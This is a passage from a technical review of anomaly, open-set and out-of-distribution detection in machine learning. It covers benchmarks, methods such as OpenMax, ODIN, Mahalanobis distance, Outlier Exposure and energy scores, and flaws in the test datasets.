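All three look for statistical outliers and assume that these are the cases the user cares about. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) calls this the "outliers-as-targets" assumption. In fraud detection, for example, it fails when a thief spends like an ordinary customer or an honest customer makes an unusual purchase.

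### Early attempts at standard tests

Researchers had many such scores but few ways to compare them. Most papers used synthetic data or data from one application, which were often private. In *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*, Emmott, Das and colleagues (2013) proposed making tests from existing classification datasets. They wanted normal and anomalous points to come from different real processes, and many tests whose properties a researcher could vary.

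They took 19 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and divided each into normal and anomalous points. If a dataset had two classes, they treated one as anomalous. If it had a numerical target, such as the strength of concrete, they split it at the median. For datasets with many classes, they trained a classifier, measured how often it confused each pair of classes, and tried to put the most easily confused ones on opposite sides of the split. They then added anomalies until they made up 0.1% to 10% of the data, and varied how closely the anomalies resembled normal points and how tightly they clustered, which produced 4,369 tests. Isolation forest was among the best three of six detectors on 17 of the 19 datasets, the one-class support vector machine on five, and support vector data description on two.

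The *Meta-Analysis*, which the same group revised in August 2016, extended the method to 25,685 tests and eight detectors. On 41% of the tests, no detector ranked the points significantly better than chance at a strict threshold. On the remaining tests, the average result corresponds to an AUROC of about 75% for isolation forest and about 64% for the one-class support vector machine. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal point, so guessing gives 50%.

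The choice of source dataset mattered more than the choice of detector. A statistical model of the AUROC results explained 50% of their variance, compared with 26% when the dataset was left out and 45% when the detector was left out. Emmott and colleagues could make either of two other detectors the winner by selecting four of the 19 datasets and then choosing the metric.

They also tried a trivial detector, which scores each point by its distance from the average of the data. Isolation forest's AUROC was only about 11% higher than this detector's on average, and the one-class support vector machine's was about 10% lower. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple detectors still do well on current benchmarks, where checking each feature for extreme values is competitive with the best deep learning methods. Such a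 check cannot find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, so the benchmarks must contain few such anomalies.

*Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which contains 58 files and 365,551 data points recorded over time. It includes real anomalies with known causes, such as the planned shutdown and later catastrophic failure of an industrial machine. Such records are hard to collect, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) warns that real anomalies may vary much more than those in any dataset.

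These tests could not show whether an image classifier would detect an unfamiliar picture. The Oregon State group had excluded datasets with more than 200 features, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Their detectors also did not have to classify anything. The *Meta-Analysis* did have an early link to AI safety. A 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, helped to fund it, although the method dates from 2013.

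### Open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a system must classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from unknown ones. Scheirer and colleagues formally defined the problem, starting from a weakness of the ordinary support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM learns a plane that separates dogs from other known animals, then labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data.

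Scheirer and colleagues called the region far from the known data open space. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the system recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere, let $O$ be the open space that it labels as that class, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both $O$ and the class's training examples. The open space risk is then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

If the region the system labels "dog" has a volume of 100, and 90 of that lies far from any training example, the open-space risk $R_O$ is 0.9. Open-set recognition means finding the function $f$ that minimises $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ is the weight given to that error. A system that rejected everything would have no open-space risk, but it would miss every dog. The definition does not specify how far from the data open space begins or how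 to measure the distance.

It does require tests with classes that were absent from training. Scheirer and colleagues measured how demanding such a test is by its openness,

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}\,.$$

If a system is trained on ten classes, has to identify those ten, and is tested on 30, the openness is $1-\sqrt{20/40}$, or about 29%. Openness is zero when the numbers of training classes, classes to identify and test classes are equal.

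Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only inputs that fall between the two. In one experiment, they trained it on photographs of one class and five others from the Caltech 256 dataset, then tested it with 87 negative classes from ImageNet. They scored it by F-measure, which combines the share of true examples found with the share of acceptances that are correct. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a system that finds one of 100 true examples and correctly rejects 100,000 others is 99.9% accurate. The new machine beat ordinary linear ones by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison, though its F-measure still fell as openness rose.

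Scheirer and colleagues distinguished this task from the reject option, which deals with doubt about particular examples rather than with examples from other classes.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applied open-set recognition to deep networks. It introduced OpenMax, a method that lets a network reject images from unknown classes. Bendale and Boult posted the paper in November 2015, seven months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and eleven months before Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline.

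An image classifier's last layer gives each of its $N$ classes a score, $v_1,\dots,v_N$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each $e^{v_j}$ by the sum of all $N$ exponentials. The probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1, so none is left for "something else". Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs receive a low probability for every class. Other researchers had also produced fooling images, which look meaningless to people but are assigned to a class with near certainty by networks.

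OpenMax uses the whole pattern of class scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces fairly high scores for other sharks and large fish, and low scores for baseballs. A fooling image may raise the hammerhead score without raising the scores of related classes.

The preparation happens after ordinary training and does not change the network. For each class, Bendale and Boult averaged the score vectors of the training images that the network had classified correctly, which gave a mean activation vector. They measured each vector's distance from this mean and fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve used to model extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve $F_j$ turns any distance from the mean of class $j$ into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.

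When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top $\alpha$ of them; $\alpha = 10$ worked best. If class $j$ has rank $i$ and the image lies at distance $d_j$ from its mean, the revised score is

$$\hat v_j = \omega_j v_j, \qquad \omega_j = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_j(d_j).$$

(This follows the description in words. The printed pseudocode has $1-F_j$ in place of $F_j$, which would penalise typical images instead of distant ones.) The amounts taken from the known classes become the score of a new "unknown" class, $\hat v_0 = \sum_j v_j(1-\omega_j)$, so the total stays the same. OpenMax then applies softmax to all $N+1$ scores. It rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

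Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of 1,000 classes scores 10 and the others score 0. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 96%. If the image lies so far from the class mean that $F_j = 0.9$, OpenMax moves 8.1 of the 10 points to "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 77%, and the system rejects the image. If the image is typical and $F_j = 0.01$, only 0.09 points move and the class keeps a probability of 95%.

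Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image network, with 80,000 images. 50,000 came from the 1,000 ImageNet classes that the network knew, 15,000 came from 360 classes that were in an earlier ImageNet competition but not the 2012 edition, and 15,000 were fooling images. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images (12.3% of the total) correctly than the unmodified network, and 3,450 more (4.3%) than a network with the best threshold on its highest softmax probability. Its F-measure was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same network's scores.

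OpenMax beat a threshold on the same score that Hendrycks and Gimpel later used for their baseline. The margin was modest, and the total combines ordinary photographs of unknown objects with fooling images, on which OpenMax worked especially well. Bendale and Boult also recommended using a sample of unknown classes to choose the method's settings. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances led OpenMax to reject more unknown images but also more known ones.

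OpenMax often misses unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. An unfamiliar species of shark, for example, produces much the same pattern of scores as a familiar one. Bendale and Boult expected the same weakness with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a classifier. OpenMax rejected an image of a hammerhead altered to be classified as a scuba diver, but they did not expect it to reject one altered to be classified as a great white shark. They left adversarial images out of the main experiment because the result would have depended on their choice of class pairs.

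### One framework for the detection tasks

By 2021 these fields had similar aims and methods but had developed largely apart. Yang and colleagues placed them in one framework, which sorts them by whether the inputs change in appearance or in class, whether the normal data have one class or several, whether the system must also classify the normal data, and whether it learns from a separate training set. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) still starts from this framework. The table follows Yang and colleagues' examples, several of which use handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

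| Task | Normal or known data | What to detect | Classify the known data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Sound items of one product | Defects | No |
| Semantic anomaly detection, or one-class novelty detection | One digit | The other nine | No |
| Multi-class novelty detection | Six digits | The other four | No |
| Open-set recognition | Six digits | The other four | Yes |
| OOD detection | CIFAR-10 | Other datasets, such as house numbers | Yes |
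| Outlier detection | The majority of a mixed collection | The few images that do not belong | No |

Some of these differences are real. Detecting a scratch on a familiar product requires different features from detecting an unknown kind of product, and a detector that does not use class labels has less information than one attached to a classifier. Clean training data also matter, because if anomalies are mixed in, a detector that fits the data too closely will classify them as normal.

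Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection have the same definition, although anomaly researchers tend to think of faults and fraud, and novelty researchers of discoveries worth learning from. Yang and colleagues consider open-set recognition and OOD detection to be the same problem for ordinary classification. Open-set researchers usually divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets. Open-set researchers also discourage training on additional data because they want a guaranteed limit on open space risk.

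Surveys also use these names inconsistently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) defines anomaly detection as learning from unfiltered data that may contain anomalies. Yang and colleagues assume that the normal class is defined in advance, and they use the name "outlier detection" when the data are mixed. By Yang and colleagues' definition, the anomaly benchmarks from Oregon State test outlier detection.

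The reject option is meant to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, which makes it closer than any task in the table to what Amodei and colleagues wanted in 2016. Yang and colleagues treat it as a related topic outside the framework.

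## The softmax baseline and the detectors compared with it

In October 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their detector uses the maximum softmax probability, which almost every classifier already computes. The softmax function turns a network's class scores, called logits, into probabilities, and the detector takes the largest as its score. The lower the score, the more likely the input comes from outside the training distribution. Chow's reject rule of 1970 relied on the same quantity. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a way to measure how well it works for deep networks, using data that other researchers could obtain.

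For images, the test has four steps:

1. Train a network to classify CIFAR-10, using its 50,000 training photographs.
2. Show the network the 10,000 test photographs (the known images) and record the maximum softmax probability for each.
3. Do the same with foreign images, meaning images from another dataset. One choice was SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene.
4. Rank all the images by this probability and measure how consistently the known images come out above the foreign ones.

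The network sees no foreign images in training, and nobody has to choose a threshold.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper counts every test image as known in one place, and only those that the network classified correctly in another. They seem to have used only the correctly classified images, since known images make up 49% of the CIFAR-10 test against random noise but 43% of the equivalent test for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), although both datasets have 10,000 test images. Leaving out misclassified images makes the task somewhat easier, because the network tends to give wrong answers lower probabilities.

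### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose three known images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and two foreign images score 0.80 and 0.55. They form six pairs of one known and one foreign image. The known image scores higher in five of them, all except the pair 0.60 and 0.80, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of known images a detector accepts against the share of foreign images it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each with one known and one foreign image, in which the detector ranks the two correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a scale they called debatable, where 90% or more is excellent and 60% to 70% is poor.

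A detector in use needs a threshold, and one with a good average ranking can still make many errors at the threshold it uses. Later papers therefore also report FPR95, the share of foreign images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. The example has only three known images, so the threshold must accept all of them to reach 95%. A threshold of 0.60 does so, but it also accepts one of the two foreign images, the one that scored 0.80, so the false positive rate is 50%.

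Neither measure depends on how common foreign inputs are. If a detector has an FPR95 of 33% and 100 of the next 100,000 inputs are foreign, it catches 67 of the 100 but also rejects 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the proportion of foreign inputs. But the researcher chooses that proportion in a test, so the AUPR on one mix is a poor guide to the AUPR on another.

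### What the baseline scored

Hendrycks and Gimpel ran the same procedure on images, text and speech. The table gives some of the results, with each network's average confidence (maximum softmax probability) on the foreign data.

| Training data | Foreign data | AUROC | Average confidence on foreign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
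| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 85% | 92% |
| 15 newsgroups | Five other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The digit classifier was on average 91% confident in its answers on random noise. That figure would badly mislead anyone who read it as the chance that the image showed the predicted digit. One cause is the exponential function in the softmax, which can turn a modest lead in the logits into near certainty. With ten classes, a top logit that exceeds nine equal ones by 3 gives a probability of 69%, and a lead of 5 gives 94%.

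Yet the same scores ranked digits above noise in 90% of pairs, because real digits usually scored higher still. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every digit scored 0.99 and every noise image 0.91, the detector would separate them perfectly, as it would with scores of 0.20 and 0.10. The probability can therefore be a useful detection score even when it is useless as a measure of confidence.

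The weakest result, 61%, came from a network trained on newswire to label each word's part of speech and tested on weblogs. Weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel marked the weblog dataset as atypically close to the training data. A deployed system is also likely to encounter this kind of change.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested the detector on noisy speech, the leading example in the 2016 safety agenda. One recogniser made more than twice as many errors when they added background noise to the recordings, and the detector separated noisy from clean speech with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. On a second network, noise raised the error only from 29.69% to 30.43%, and the AUROC ranged from 68% to 94% depending on the type of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw the lower AUROCs as room for improvement. But if the goal is to detect when a model is performing badly,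 as in the 2016 agenda, a weak response to noise that barely affects performance seems about right.

Hendrycks and Gimpel improved on the softmax baseline with an "abnormality module". They added a part to the network that reconstructs its input, and trained a small scorer to tell clean training examples from artificially distorted ones. On the second speech network, this raised the AUROC to between 95% and 100% for noises not used to train the scorer.

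The paper's second task was to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong on ordinary test data. The maximum softmax probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, although it still averaged 80% for wrong answers on CIFAR-10.

### What it gave other researchers

The detector was very simple, and the paper was more useful as a way to compare methods. It reused public datasets, fixed the evaluation measures, released the code and gave baseline scores for later methods to improve on. Anyone with a trained classifier could run the comparison without collecting or labelling data, because the dataset an image came from determined whether it counted as in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

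Hendrycks and Gimpel advised researchers to compute the softmax score on their own classifier and compare new detectors with that instead of with the published figures, because networks improve. They also asked for tests on text as well as images, because results from vision might not carry over. The field followed the first recommendation more closely than the second. Three of the four best-known successors reported results only on images.

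Salehi and colleagues later wrote in a survey that the baseline paper "coined" the term "out-of-distribution detection", and that earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often used poor or proprietary datasets. Hendrycks coauthored the survey, as did Yixuan Li, who helped develop two of the successors, so this is partly the participants' own account. The complaint about data fits what the Oregon State group had found in anomaly detection, but it doesn't fit all earlier work, since Bendale and Boult had tested OpenMax on public ImageNet photographs in 2015.

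### ODIN: a higher temperature and a small nudge

In June 2017, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which leaves the trained network unchanged and makes two changes to the score. The first is to divide every logit $f_i(x)$ by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$S_i(x;T)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j(x)/T}} .$$

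Ordinary classification uses $T=1$, but Liang and colleagues found that a temperature as high as 1,000 worked well, and used an approximation to explain why. At high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and all the others, rather than mainly on the gaps to the next-highest logits, as it does at $T=1$.

An example with invented logits for ten classes shows the effect of temperature. A picture of a dog gets 12 for "dog", 10 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes. An out-of-distribution picture gets 8 for one class and 3 for each of the other nine. Ordinary softmax wrongly ranks the dog lower, at 88% against 94%, because the dog looks a little like a cat. At $T=1{,}000$ the dog scores 10.10% and the out-of-distribution picture 10.05%, so the order is right. As Salehi and colleagues point out, scores this close to $1/N$ no longer mean anything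 as confidence.

The second change is to alter the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the score of the predicted class $\hat y$ responds to a change in each pixel. ODIN changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises that score. This reverses a well-known attack that alters pixels to make a network less certain of the right answer. In-distribution images tend to have larger gradients than out-of-distribution ones, so their scores rise more and the gap between the two groups' scores widens. ODIN uses the altered image only for detection, and the network still classifies the original.

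The headline result was a fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with patches cut from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the out-of-distribution images. AUROC rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%, because the baseline was already high. The improvement depended heavily on the network. With the same images, FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% on one Wide ResNet and from 49.8% to 36.7% on a smaller one.

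ODIN had an advantage that a deployed detector would not have. For each foreign dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and chose the temperature and $\varepsilon$ that worked best on them. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), which removed the need for such tuning, notes that the original method used a separate $\varepsilon$ for each foreign dataset in the benchmark. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images did not appear to matter, but later results for ODIN cast doubt on that.

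The ODIN paper also includes a much harder test, which trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and treated the other 20 as out-of-distribution. ODIN barely improved on the baseline, lowering FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1%. On the same network, it cut FPR95 for the TinyImageNet patches from 72.9% to 22.7%. The gains came on images from a different dataset as well as different classes.

### Distance from the training classes

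Hendrycks and Gimpel had suggested that an input might be out-of-distribution if it lies unusually far from other examples of its predicted class. In July 2018, Lee, Lee and colleagues turned this idea into a detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector used the features $f(x)$, the list of numbers the network computes just before its logits.

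They first averaged the features of the training images in each class $c$ to get a mean $\hat\mu_c$. They then computed one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for all the classes, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score of a new image is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest mean:

$$M(x)=\max_c\; -\left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right).$$

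The matrix makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training images vary a lot. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in the first adds 25 to the squared distance, but the same deviation in the second adds only 0.25.

The Mahalanobis detector treats the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues noted that if features are distributed this way, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax classifier. However, a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. They gave better evidence for the Gaussian assumption by showing that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

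On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the foreign images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the foreign images while accepting 95% of the known ones. This detection rate is 100% minus FPR95. The baseline detected 32.5% and ODIN 86.6%. Lee and colleagues then changed the input slightly, as ODIN does, and combined the distances from several layers of the network, which together raised detection to 96.4%.

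The additions also need tuning. Lee and colleagues tuned them on either images from the foreign dataset itself or adversarial versions of known images. The second method requires no foreign data. The table gives the share of SVHN images that each detector caught.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, tuned on SVHN | CIFAR-10, tuned on adversarial images | CIFAR-100, tuned on SVHN | CIFAR-100, tuned on adversarial images |
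|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline (no tuning) | 32.5% | 32.5% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 40.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.4% | 75.8% | 91.9% | 41.9% |

With SVHN as the foreign dataset, ODIN tuned without samples of the foreign images lost most of its advantage on CIFAR-10 and did worse than the baseline on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector stayed ahead, but on CIFAR-100 it caught fewer than half as many foreign images as before. The loss was often small for other foreign datasets, though nobody can know beforehand which case a deployed system will face. For example, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the share of TinyImageNet images that the Mahalanobis detector caught fell only from 97.1% to 95.5%.

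### Outlier Exposure

A network that has never met a foreign image has no reason to be unsure about one. In December 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed showing the classifier a large and varied set of outliers in training and teaching it to be uncertain about all of them. The outliers come from a different dataset than the foreign images in the test. For a classifier, the training objective is

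$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\!\left[-\log f_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\!\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\right],$$

where $f_c$ is now the probability of class $c$ and $k$ is the number of classes. The first term is the usual one and rewards the right answer on known data. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With ten classes, an even spread has a penalty of 2.30, while 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others has a penalty of 4.15. For images, the weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

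Hendrycks and colleagues trained an existing CIFAR-10 classifier for ten more passes with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. Averaged over the foreign datasets, AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% and FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The method also worked for text, raising AUROC on the 20 Newsgroups collection from 82.7% to 97.7% with sentences from Wikipedia as the outliers.

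These FPR95 figures are not comparable with ODIN's. Hendrycks and colleagues treated the foreign images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the foreign ones. In the five-image example, the detector must reject every image that scores 0.80 or less to catch both foreign images. It then also rejects one of the three known images, so the FPR95 is 33%, compared with 50% under the other definition. The AUROC is 83% either way.

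The kind of outliers used in training affects how well detection works. When the outliers were pictures with added noise, the network learned to recognise only that noise. Outliers made by a generative network also did much worse than real pictures. More varied outliers helped, up to a point. With CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for CIFAR-10, going from 10 classes to 30 raised the average AUPR from 78.5% to 85.1%, but going to 50 added almost nothing. The number of pictures mattered less, and 50,000 did nearly as well as the full collection.

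Part of the gain may come from the fact that a broad sample of the web already contains scenes and textures like those in the test, even if no picture appears in both. This cannot explain all of it, since a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at detecting emojis and street-sign letters. The method fits Hendrycks and Gimpel's aim of keeping the test data unseen better than ODIN does, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data and did not retune it for each foreign dataset.

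### Why the likelihood of an image fails as a score

All of these detectors start from a classifier. A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns how probable each image is, and reject images with a low probability density, or likelihood. Many older novelty detectors worked this way on data with few features.

In October 2018, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* showed that a generative model's likelihood can be a poor way to detect out-of-distribution images. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same with PixelCNN++. Its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 15.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually gave the SVHN images higher likelihoods. The same model still detected one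 type of random noise perfectly. Outlier Exposure raised its AUROC on SVHN to 75.8%.

The 2018 paper analyzed one restricted version of Glow, a model that builds images through reversible steps, and found that the problem with these two datasets would persist whatever the model's parameter values, so more training would not fix it. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the pixels rather than what the pictures show.

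*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) sets out competing explanations for why models can give foreign images a high likelihood. One is that the densest point of a distribution need not be a typical one. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image were drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image with the highest density would be a uniform grey, with every value at 0, but nearly every image drawn from the distribution would lie about 55 units away from it. A foreign image that is smoother than the training images could get a high likelihood in a similar way. A second explanation is that the models' estimates contain errors, and a third is that low-level features common to many datasets dominate the likelihood.

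*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists attempted fixes, including comparing two likelihoods, correcting for image complexity, and testing whether a likelihood is typical instead of merely high. Researchers now call the problem the likelihood paradox and are still working on it, as in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

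### The energy score

The failure of likelihood left classifiers as the more practical starting point. In October 2020, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing the softmax probability with the energy

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. (The general formula includes a temperature, but they found that 1 works well.) A high energy marks the input as foreign. Researchers usually report the negative energy, so that known images have the higher scores. It is close to the largest logit when one class dominates.

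The difference from the softmax is easy to see. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the negative energy by 5. As *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) puts it, the softmax "normalizes away absolute logit magnitude", and the energy keeps it. The two scores are linked by

$$\log \max_i p_i(x)=E(x)+\max_i f_i(x).$$

Known images tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so the two partly cancel on the right-hand side. Liu and colleagues gave the example of a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with almost the same softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. In the invented example of the dog and the foreign picture, the negative energies are 12.1 and 8.1, so energy also ranks them correctly, without a change of temperature.

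Liu and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that energy is "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs because training lowers the energy of the correct answer on known data. The usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit of an image can therefore give that image any energy without changing the loss, and the amount can differ between images. The loss alone does not force known images to have low energy, although experiments have found that trained networks usually give them low energy.

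The energy score reduced average FPR95 from the softmax baseline's 51.0% to 33.0% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and six other datasets as out-of-distribution data. Average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the textures dataset, one of the six, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Liu and colleagues also used energy in training, with the same outliers as Outlier Exposure. They added the loss

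$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\!\left[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\!\left[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\right],$$

which penalises known images with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) later proved that an ideal learner would turn this into an ordinary two-way classifier between the known training images and the outliers. Nothing in the objective itself covers a foreign image unlike both.

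The comparison used one type of network and the same six out-of-distribution datasets for the baseline and all four of its successors. The figures are averages over those six datasets.

| Detector | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | No | 51.0% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| ODIN | No | 35.7% | 91.1% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
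| Mahalanobis | No | 37.1% | 93.3% | 54.0% | 84.1% |
| Energy score | No | 33.0% | 91.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 8.5% | 98.3% | 58.1% | 85.2% |
| Energy training | Yes | 3.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 88.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the outliers made far more difference than the choice of score. Among the detectors without them, energy did only slightly better than ODIN, and its main advantage was that it needs no tuning. With 100 classes, every detector did much worse, and even the best accepted nearly half of the out-of-distribution images. Comparisons between papers are less reliable than this one because researchers tune the detectors in different ways, as *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) warns.

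### The same scores on ImageNet

Researchers still use the 2016 baseline as a reference. *TriScore* (2026), which proposes a new detector, compares it with 15 others that work on an unchanged classifier, including the softmax, ODIN and energy scores. But the tests have moved from CIFAR to datasets with larger photographs and more classes, where the early gains look smaller.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports average AUROC over five out-of-distribution datasets at ImageNet scale. The softmax baseline scores 81.6%, ODIN 83.6% and energy 84.0%. The original Mahalanobis detector, which clearly beat the baseline in 2018, scores only 66.7%. It is the best of the four on textures, at 89.8%, but on the hardest dataset it scores 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The baseline, ODIN and energy all score about 72% on that dataset.

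The evidence against distance scores is not conclusive. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 detectors on a new set of foreign images, and for every network some version of the Mahalanobis score is the best or within 2.3 points of the best. Even the best combination of network and detector has an FPR95 of 64.4%, so it accepts almost two thirds of the foreign images.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the softmax score both to detect out-of-distribution inputs and to detect a classifier's mistakes on in-distribution data. *VOLTA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that many detectors that beat the softmax score at the first task are worse than it at the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists mistake detection as a separate subject.

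## Faults found in out-of-distribution detection tests

Most of the tests described so far label an image as in-distribution or out-of-distribution according to the dataset it came from. But datasets also differ in resolution, cropping and style, so a detector can score well without responding to unfamiliar content. The two datasets may also show some of the same things, and a detector can then score badly because it correctly treats those images as familiar.

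Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on datasets that included shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes. The resizing left obvious artefacts that make detection trivial, so *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excluded both sets.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, looked for such shortcuts inside a network. They trained it on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation after each of its four blocks of layers. Images from the other six classes produced much the same activations as images from the training classes in the early blocks, which respond to edges and texture, and differed only in the later blocks. SVHN's images of house numbers already differed in the early blocks, so image statistics alone can separate them from CIFAR-10 images. This may also be why ODIN's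 large gains on other datasets almost vanished when Liang and colleagues held out 20 classes of CIFAR-100 instead.

### Known classes in the outside set

A test is also flawed if the outside images show classes that the network was trained on. Tests with ImageNet are prone to this because its 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the outside sets commonly used with ImageNet. They counted an image as contaminated if an object from any ImageNet class was visible, even in the background, and left out unclear cases. With 400 images, the estimated share of contaminated images in each set is accurate to about five percentage points.

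| Outside set | Contaminated images | Example of an overlap (outside label, ImageNet class) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | Hayfield, hay |
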